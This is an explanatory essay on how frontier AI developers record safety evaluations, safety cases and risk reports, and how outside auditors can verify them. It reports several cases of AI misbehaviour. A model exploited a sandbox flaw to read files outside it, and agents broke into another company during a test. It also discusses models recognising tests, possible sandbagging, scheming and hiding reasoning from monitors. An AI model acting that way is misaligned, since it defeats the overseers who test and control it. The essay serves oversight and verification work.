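# Documenting and verifying frontier AI developers' safety work for outside reviewers

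## What developers record about safety, and who needs to check it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the usual examples, though laws define the term differently, by computing power, revenue or both. Before these companies release a model, they test it for dangerous abilities and add safeguards against misuse. Outsiders know about this work mostly from what the companies write. When a company writes that its new model cannot help anyone build a novel weapon, it makes a safety claim, which is a statement that could be true or false and that outsiders may want to check.

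A safety test, or evaluation, usually means giving the model questions or tasks and scoring the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions about virology, some with images. Human experts average 0.221. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and its more restricted twin, Claude Fable 5.1. A mitigation is a step the developer then takes to keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Claude Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8.

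### From the test log to the incident report

Developers start testing a model well before release. They save copies, called snapshots, at several points in training and test many of them. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do. For each run, engineers and their software can log prompts, transcripts, scores and version numbers. Few people outside the company ever read these logs. They have gaps wherever nobody turned logging on, and the gaps are hard to notice from the logs alone.

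A company's safety framework is its standing policy on which abilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Whether a test score is worrying depends on this policy. The company's leadership writes the framework, and anyone can read it. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company keeps a second framework for its duties under Californian and EU law. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. A framework contains intentions but no results, and the company can rewrite it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the third version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". By August 2026 Anthropic had updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

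A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated setting. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, trace the tool to nuclear energy and other safety-critical industries. The developer's staff write the argument for whoever must approve the system, and sometimes for outside reviewers. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is much like a safety case. It makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning a model that acts on aims its makers did not intend. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that the company has thought of the threats that matter. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A reader can see from such an argument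 which claims to question, but would still need the raw results to know whether they hold.

Most outsiders first see this work in the system card, the public report that a developer issues with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a typical example. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It reports no sustained doubling in the pace of its own development that it could attribute to AI, and no critical jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards). However, when Anthropic tested the models as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those it compared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same day, opened its paragraph on safety with the best score to date on the company's automated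 behavioural audit. Both results can be true because they come from different tests, but someone who read only the announcement would get a more favourable impression of the model's safety.

Developers tend not to explain in the card how they got their numbers. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described transparency as poor, and NPR found that published results often came with little detail. Most of the testing also happens in-house. Anthropic acknowledges this for Fable 5.1, and Kumari reports the same of the leading developers generally in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

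The Opus 5.5 card includes outside work by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had access to the model over ten business days and ran five tasks under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR studied whether the model would speed up AI research. It did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic accurately says that external testing was "consistent with" its finding on AI research, but this supports less than a casual reader might assume.

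Longer documents don't necessarily help. Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, but thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complained that he had no way to interpret some of the scores and that the comparisons switched between older models so that the new one always won. Comparing models from different companies is even harder. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that laboratories often test different things, or run the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings.

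Many model releases come with no published safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only nine of the models had one by launch. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, and the Chinese companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

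In a risk report, which is broader than a system card, the developer assesses the danger from all its models together and from its own conduct. Anthropic has committed to producing one every three to six months, and the August 2026 report covers its models and actions up to 15 July. The public gets a redacted version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and made no redactions, but the reviewers had only the company's account of its evidence and no logs to check it against. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

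The last type of record is the incident report, which describes what happened in a particular failure, what it affected and what the developer changed afterwards. It can cover only failures that someone noticed. The developer writes it, and who reads it depends on the law or the developer's own choice. Incident reports sometimes appear inside the other documents. In the Fable 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic discloses that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic itself rated the incident as low severity.

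### Who has to decide something

| Reader | What the reader has to decide |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the developer has met its duties, and whether to step in |
| Auditor | Whether the developer's claims are true and its practices meet a standard |
| Evaluator | What a model can do, and how well a safeguard holds |
| Insurer | Whether to cover the risk, and at what price |
| Business customer | Whether the model is safe enough for a particular job |
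| Court | Whether the developer took reasonable care before a harm occurred |
| Public | Whether to trust the company, and what rules to ask for |

Readers of developers' safety records need different information, and a document that satisfies one can be nearly useless to another. An auditor, in the sense used in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), needs deep access to non-public information, and an audit can offer higher levels of confidence as that access increases.

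An evaluator mostly needs time with the model. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and got four. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an evaluation often requires 20 days or more.

Business customers need test results for the product on sale. Anthropic ran the agent tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it applies in production. That is a sensible way to study the model, but a bank deciding whether to give the product access to its systems also needs results with those safeguards in place.

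Courts judge precautions after the fact. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Although going without one was common practice, the court found a breach of duty by comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost. A developer that defends its testing as normal for the industry could face the same reasoning, and would then want records showing what it knew and what it weighed at the time.

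The best evidence about insurers comes from nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that thorough governance documentation can reduce an operator's liability exposure and make insurance easier to get. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to AI, because nuclear insurers have decades of practice in judging such documentation.

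### Money spent, work done, risk reduced

A safety document can prove that the developer spent money on safety work, that it did the work, or that the work lowered the risk. Readers can easily mistake proof of one for proof of the next.

Anthropic ran an exercise on Mythos 5.1 with the firm Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates, some of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. An invoice for this exercise would prove that money was spent, while the plans and grade sheets would prove that the work took place. The finding is mildly bad news about risk, since it suggests that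 the model can largely make up for missing expertise, and the exercise alone did not make anyone safer. To show that it had reduced the risk, Anthropic would have to act on the result and then demonstrate that its safeguard works.

Sometimes a developer builds a safeguard and the risk stays the same. Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it disclosed that for eleven months from May 2025 these filters had been disabled on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that a flag meant for internal use disabled both the blocking and the logging of alerts, so an exchange that should have raised an alert left no record of one. The gap covered about 50,000 contractors and some 133 million exchanges. Throughout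 that period, the design documents, the test results and the payroll records for the team that built the filters would all have been genuine.

Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, review the traffic. The model flagged 1,197 exchanges, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards for testing. People read the 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse. So the lapse may well have done no harm, though the evidence for that comes from the company's own search with its own model. Anthropic concluded that other problems of this kind, still unknown to it, were now more likely. It raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, presents this change as a downgrade of the company's February verdict.

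A test can also run exactly as planned but measure the wrong thing. One evaluation in the Fable 5.1 card asks whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten, well short of the level that Anthropic set for even low concern. But Anthropic doubts that the scores track whether a design would work in a laboratory, and it intends to drop the test. A complete and honest log of that evaluation would prove that the test was run, but it would leave the danger about as uncertain as before. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports on a November 2026 post in which the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The post's example was a model that refuses every question about suicide, which scores well on refusals but fails to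 help a person in crisis.

### Why a developer's word is not enough, and what it may fairly keep back

The company that wants to release a model also chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes up the results. Kierans and colleagues add that competition rewards companies for putting capability ahead of thorough safety work. Problems can go unreported under these conditions even if nobody lies. The same paper describes research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so that critical problems persisted even though procedures were formally correct. The eleven-month gap seems to have been more innocent, because Anthropic did not know about it when it published its February report and so could not have disclosed it there. Developers concede that outsiders need more than their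 word. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes of its progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Some details of training data and methods are trade secrets that are worth money to a rival. Anthropic already restricts how some customers can edit a conversation's earlier context, to make its models' capabilities harder to copy. Publishing can also weaken security. An appendix to Anthropic's August Risk Report describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, under headings that include "Important limitations". Reviewers need that list of limitations, but it would also be useful to an intruder. The hardest material to share is itself hazardous. Experts who tried to plan chemical and biological attacks with Mythos 5.1 rated the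 resulting scenarios as largely feasible, so the transcripts are among the last things Anthropic should publish, even though they would best support its claims about the model.

The public cannot tell whether a redaction hides sensitive technical details or something embarrassing to the developer. The need to protect such details is a reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason not to show them to a few vetted people under agreed terms. Decker and Rauhut's template for nuclear operators calls for roughly this kind of documentation, full enough to satisfy outsiders while protecting what is sensitive. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it let METR's reviewers read the internal Risk Report, though it kept a veto over what they could publish.

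## What makes a safety record checkable

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal risk report but had no logs to compare it with. Such access is useful only if the developer has kept records detailed enough for reviewers to check its claims, which depends largely on how engineers write up individual tests.

A developer might write in a system card, "Our safeguard refused 98% of 500 hazardous biology requests." The safeguard is a filter that screens requests before the model answers them. Even if the claim is true, an outsider can't check it, because the developer hasn't said which requests it used, what counted as a refusal, which version of the model was running, or what happened in the ten cases where the filter failed.

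### The parts of a checkable record

A record is checkable if a reader who doubts the claim could use it to find out whether the claim is false. To check the 98% figure, that reader would need roughly the following.

| Property | What the developer should keep in this example |
|---|---|
| Precise claim | What counts as a hazardous request and as a refusal, in which languages, and whether the user gets one message or many |
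| Link to evidence | A reference that leads from the sentence in the system card to the test run, and from there to all 500 transcripts and grades |
| Model version | Exact identifiers for the model and the filter, with the settings of both |
| Repeatable method | The requests, the number of tries at each, the grading instructions and any human checks on the grader |
| Date | When staff wrote the test plan, ran the test and reviewed the result |
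| Named person | Who ran the test, and who accepted 98% as good enough |
| Failures | The ten transcripts, plus any runs that the developer abandoned or left out |

Two honest graders might disagree about whether a model "refused" a request if it declined and then gave half of the procedure anyway. Broad claims such as "our models are trustworthy" are also difficult to check, because it is unclear what would disprove them. They often become checkable only when someone divides them into narrower claims. For example, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four separate claims: that training gave no incentive for such subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted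 it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A single transcript of an attempt would disprove the claim about internal use.

A claim about a safeguard also needs a pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends that developers set thresholds in pairs, so that if a measure of the model's danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguard must reach another. Our developer might have written in advance that once the model passed a certain virology test, the filter had to stop 99% of hazardous requests. A reviewer would then know that 98% was a fail, but without such a rule would have no standard to judge it by.

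Aviation has long linked claims to evidence. Kierans and colleagues explain that DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, which lets the authorities audit it. They argue that these requirements helped innovation in aviation by making liability more predictable.

The versions of the model and filter matter because developers test many model snapshots and may keep adjusting filters until release. Engineers can identify a file with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The filter needs its own fingerprint because a small change to its sensitivity could move the refusal rate by several percentage points even if the model stayed the same.

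An outsider who repeats the test with 500 new requests, drawn by the same method, should get close to 490 refusals. The count will probably not be exactly 490, because language models usually answer with some randomness and the new requests would differ from the old ones. Fifteen failures would be unremarkable, but twenty-five would be hard to explain by chance, because two equally good runs would differ by that much only about once in a hundred times.

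When a safety record names the person who signed it, the reviewer has someone to question, and the signer probably checks it more carefully before signing. The developer can leave the name out of the public version.

If a developer reports that its filter refused 490 of 500 hazardous requests, the ten failures may be the most informative part of the record. Ten failures that all concern one pathogen would be more alarming than ten scattered across minor questions, because they would show a weakness that an attacker could find. Unreported runs matter too. If the developer tried five filters, each with a true failure rate of 3%, each would fail 15 times in 500 on average. But if the tests were independent, the best of the five would typically fail about 11 times, and the developer could truthfully report that it refused 98%.

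### Records made at the time

An example from systems engineering shows why a number is hard to check when the reasons for it aren't recorded with it. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) describes a design model that requires a vehicle to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. The model gives no derivation, source or author for the 10 metres, and doesn't indicate whether the figure is a rough target or a verified result. When Ji asked a chatbot to explain the value, it correctly worked out that the vehicle would have to brake at about 3.9 g, which is more than tyres can manage on any surface. But this answer came from the chatbot's training, not from the record. Another tool might have given a different answer, and the engineers would have had nothing in the record to show which was right. In Ji's scenario, the reasons were in review minutes, safety notes and a log of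 open items when the engineers wrote the requirement, but no one had attached them to the number.

Like Ji's chatbot, a person who reconstructs a safety record a year later can give a plausible reason why the team tested 500 requests and dropped another 40, but they are inferring it. They also know how the test came out and what the reviewer hopes to see. Tax authorities have the same difficulty when firms write up their research only after claiming relief for it. If the developer can show a plan written before the run, the reviewer can rule out that the developer chose the pass mark after seeing the score. Some evidence also disappears, because nobody can rerun the test once engineers have replaced the filter and deleted the old snapshot.

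Old records are also easy to edit. OpenAI has recommended that developers keep transcripts of their AI agents in write-once storage. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this would make investigations more reliable and prevent inadvertent edits. It would also make it harder for the agents to hide what they did. Write-once storage can't help if an engineer records the wrong thing or a stray setting turns off logging, as happened at Anthropic for eleven months.

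A late assessment can still be useful if the developer kept records from the time. Anthropic had kept the exchanges from those months, so it could review them later, and in principle an outsider could repeat the assessment and see whether they agreed. A late summary without such records would be far less useful.

### What the 98% cannot settle

Suppose the developer has kept everything in the table. A sample of 500 still gives only a range for the filter's true failure rate. A standard way to calculate the range when failures are rare is the Wilson interval. With *n* requests, an observed failure rate *p*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

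(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 10 failures in 500, this gives (0.0238 ± 0.0129) / 1.0077, or about 1.1% to 3.6%. The filter might therefore plausibly let through 11 to 36 of every thousand requests like these.

The formula assumes that the requests are independent, and they may not be. A test writer might think of 50 requests and word each of them ten ways. If the filter treats all ten wordings alike, the developer effectively has one failure in 50, and the interval widens to between 0.4% and 10.5%. The formula also assumes that every grade is correct. If an automated grader mistook ten partly helpful answers for refusals, the filter actually failed 20 times, a rate of 4%, which is outside the original interval.

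The larger doubts are about what the test of 500 requests measures. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) borrows two ideas from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it reflects what it is meant to measure. Our test could give a score of 98% every time and still be a poor measure of protection against attacks. The staff may have written blunt requests that no careful attacker would send. They may have trained the filter on the same 500 requests, in which case the score mostly reflects memorization. Or the model may have known too little biology to help an attacker, so that refusing made no difference.

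Attackers can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within 35 attempts and about an 87% chance within 100. Real attempts aren't independent. The filter might block the same request every time, which would make those figures too high, but an attacker who learns from each refusal could do much better than 2%. A developer can hire people to attack the filter (red-teaming) and record how long they took, but a failed attack may only mean that they ran out of time. Kasirzadeh counts the limits of red-teaming among the weaknesses of safety assessments.

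Reviewers also need to know whether the public gets what the developer tested. Matching fingerprints can show that the files are the same, but not that the filter is switched on for every customer. Behaviour can differ even when the software is identical, because some models recognise that they are in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often "metagame" (roughly, reason about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The test therefore made them look worse than they were, the opposite of what most people would have guessed. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was still of some use for comparing them. Our developer's rate in live use could therefore be higher or lower than 98%, and the developer should measure it.

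A larger test of 50,000 requests from the same source, with the same 2% failure rate, would narrow the interval to about 1.9% to 2.1%, but we would know no more about attackers or the released product.

### The example as a safety case

The developer has to supply the reasoning that connects the test to a conclusion about risk, and a safety case is a way to lay out that reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. People often draw this explanation as a tree, with the conclusion at the top, smaller claims beneath it, and the evidence for each claim at the bottom. The argument is the reason the smaller claims together are enough to establish the larger one.

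For our developer, a much simplified tree might look like this:

- **Top claim:** with the filter in place, the released model does not appreciably help a person without expert training to make a biological weapon.
- **Argument:** to get such help, a person must either find requests that the filter misses or reach the model without the filter, and neither will get them far.
  - The filter stops nearly all hazardous requests. *Evidence:* the run of 500, with its transcripts and its interval of 1.1% to 3.6%.
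  - The 500 requests resemble what a real attacker would ask. *Evidence:* a list by biologists of the hard steps in making a weapon, and notes on how staff wrote requests from it.
  - Attackers who adapt do not do much better. *Evidence:* logs from outside testers who had two weeks to beat the filter.
  - Customers get the version that the developer tested, with the filter on. *Evidence:* matching fingerprints, and a daily check of the live product with known hazardous requests.
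  - The answers that slip through are of little use. *Evidence:* biologists' assessments of the ten failures, and records of how quickly staff close suspicious accounts.

The sentence in the system card provided evidence for one of the five branches. If the fourth branch fails because the filter is off for some customers, the conclusion fails for those customers, however good the 500-request test was. The tree also makes it easier to notice what the developer forgot. For example, no branch covers theft of the model's weights, the files a thief could run on another computer without the filter.

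Specialists call this tree a control argument, in which safeguards prevent harm even if the model could cause it. Stelling and colleagues describe two other common kinds. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If that succeeded here, the filter would hardly matter. In an alignment argument, the developer tries to show that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. This would help little in our example, because the danger comes from the person asking.

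A real safety case would be far longer than our tree. When Anthropic published some sketches of safety cases, it estimated that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. It wrote that the aim should be a "clear and checkable argument", ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Nobody yet knows how to do this well for frontier AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists problems it considers unsolved, starting with how to word the claim at the top. In our tree, much depends on what "appreciably" means.

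Another of the institute's open problems is how to put a number on confidence. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of our five branches, and the branches are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. That seems low for a decision about biological weapons, but the branches are probably not independent, and the 90% was itself a guess. The institute is also unsure how far the results of evaluations generalise, and whether future models might deliberately underperform in them. I therefore think safety cases are useful for now mainly because they let critics see which step they disagree with. Outside reviewers have already examined a safety case from Google DeepMind.

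### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI endorsed safety cases as a goal for training as well as release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

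The guidelines come in three groups: technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Under the technical safeguards, The Indian Express reports, developers should review training data both with AI agents and by hand, and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to earn reward. They should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. During training, a live monitor should be able to alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

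The operational part is closer to ordinary paperwork. It includes written dissents, in which staff explain beforehand how the run might go wrong, a statement of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. After an incident, the developer should look for the root cause, write a postmortem and disclose what happened. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto as well. He would also count it as an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right to me, at least for attempts, because a log of blocked attempts is one of the few records that could show whether a safeguard is preventing anything.

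His more basic objection is that a developer could do everything on the list and still not have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The list consists mostly of measures and records, which belong near the bottom of a tree. Someone still has to argue that together they make the run safe enough, and to consider dangers that nobody has listed. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so they would not have required our developer to document its biology filter.

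OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved from there to the public. It added that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A reader can't tell from this wording whether either body looked at a particular model, but dated minutes with names on them would show whether it had.

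### Scoring what companies publish

Researchers without access to internal records can at least grade the public documents. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, following a scheme that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others earlier that year. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and their reasoning. Readers who think a score is unfair can therefore look up why the company got it, whereas most of the frameworks don't let readers check their reasoning in this way.

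Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without tying them to anything measurable. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks might be better understood as tools for the companies' own use than as a way for outsiders to hold the companies to account.

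The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers a wider range of disclosures, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies, so it does not show exactly how much each firm's openness declined.

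STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, is closer to our example because it deals with individual tests. It covers evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, and developers who follow it report how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how humans perform on the same questions. STREAM draws on consultation with 23 experts and includes a three-page template. It is for tests of what a model can do, so it doesn't strictly cover a test of a filter, but most of the same reporting questions apply.

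Framework scores go out of date quickly. The December scores for Anthropic and OpenAI describe an earlier set of documents. Anthropic has since moved to the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules and builds on its older Preparedness Framework, which remains in force. Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments that seemed to have weakened between versions without clear justification. They point out that without a published log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible update or a weakening of the commitment.

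One objection to all these scores is that they measure disclosure rather than safety. A careless company with well-written documents could outscore a careful one that publishes little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. If customers or regulators started to reward high scores, companies would have more incentive to write for the scorers.

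They reply that explicit commitments are still useful. When a company states how much risk it will accept, outsiders can compare its later conduct with that standard and more easily notice if the standard slips. One company's commitment also makes it harder for rivals to claim that the same step is impractical. I find this convincing as a defence of scoring, but it doesn't make the scores a measure of risk. Anthropic scored 34% and Cohere 8%, so outsiders have more to hold Anthropic to, but Cohere's models could well be safer because they are less capable.

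## How outside reviewers verify a developer's claims

SaferAI's scores measure how much a company has written down, not whether any of it is true. An outsider can check that only by testing the company's models or seeing its unpublished records. People call this work evaluation, verification or auditing, though these terms mean different things.

Suppose a developer reports that its filter refused 98% of 500 hazardous requests. A reviewer verifies this claim by recounting the refusals in the original transcripts and checking which version of the filter was running. An evaluator measures how well the filter works by sending it 500 new requests. If the evaluator got 96%, that would not show the developer's figure was wrong, because the requests were different.

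In a detailed January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for outside work that both verifies a company's claims and evaluates its systems and practices against a standard, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 98% of hazardous requests, but its own policy requires 99%. An auditor would confirm the 98% figure and report that the filter had failed to meet the policy. The paper's several dozen contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would presumably get more of it if companies adopted the proposal.

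An auditor in this scheme examines the whole company. Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the overall risk. A company may run many versions of a model, some with wider permissions than the public product. It may loosen a filter the week after the audit, or secure its public service well while leaving the model's weights exposed. During Anthropic's eleven-month gap, the filters were off on the platforms where contractors rate answers, so an auditor who tested only the public product would presumably have found them working.

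### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and an auditor would state in the report which level the audit reached.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through the same kind of interface as a customer but with filters that the auditor can switch off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself |
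| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety cases; records of decisions; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; detailed accounts of computing power; internal messages about safety; anything else the auditor asks for | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
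| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, for several separate teams, with unannounced inspections and logs that reveal tampering | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat |

After a three-week AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could also report having rerun the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. This should catch sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable results, but probably not a carefully organised deception. Catching that takes AAL-3, where the auditor can compare the company's computing power with its declared projects and notice a large undeclared training run. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as a government checking whether a rival country is keeping to a treaty. It would depend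 partly on attestation by the hardware.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want the leading companies, for example those that had a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year, to reach AAL-2 soon. In January they thought AAL-1 was already feasible and AAL-2 would be by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in it. With much less confidence, they guessed that AAL-3 would become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

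The levels rank audits by access and effort but don't include error rates. Someone who learns that an audit reached AAL-2 knows what the auditor looked at, but not how often such audits miss a false claim.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluations fell short of AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They worked under private contracts whose terms varied by company, and they usually tested a model once and did not retest it after later changes. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest AAL-1 audits, but acknowledge that some other industries would not call such work an audit.

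### The developers' more cautious account

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, expects less of outside reviewers than Brundage and colleagues do. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as useful "in appropriate contexts" and as a complement to internal work. Assessors can confirm what the developer did, test the model with their own methods, or contribute expertise the developer lacks, for example in classified subjects. The report does not cover auditing, which partly explains the difference.

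The Forum describes three ways for assessors to check a developer's claims. They can rerun a test, which often exposes small but important faults, such as a scoring rule with a hidden bias or a result that changes with the wording of a prompt. To do this, they need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. They can instead review the test's design without running it, which might show that a biology test measures general knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, but won't reveal a bug in the code. Or they can go through the whole argument from evidence to conclusion and look for weak steps.

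Because rerunning everything is expensive, the Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and that light confirmation may be enough for models far from any threshold. This is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but it has a large weakness because the developer's own tests determine how far away the threshold seems. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer will bring in outsiders too late or ask them to do too little. The Forum leaves the timing and depth of outside work to the developer. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their methods and widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected, which gives some protection against this mistake.

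### What six reviewers found without inside access

Google DeepMind argues in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed it. The team included members from Arcadia Impact, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, and each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

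DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming rests on two claims, and the conclusion follows if both are true. The first is that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and where it is running. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as tests suggest.

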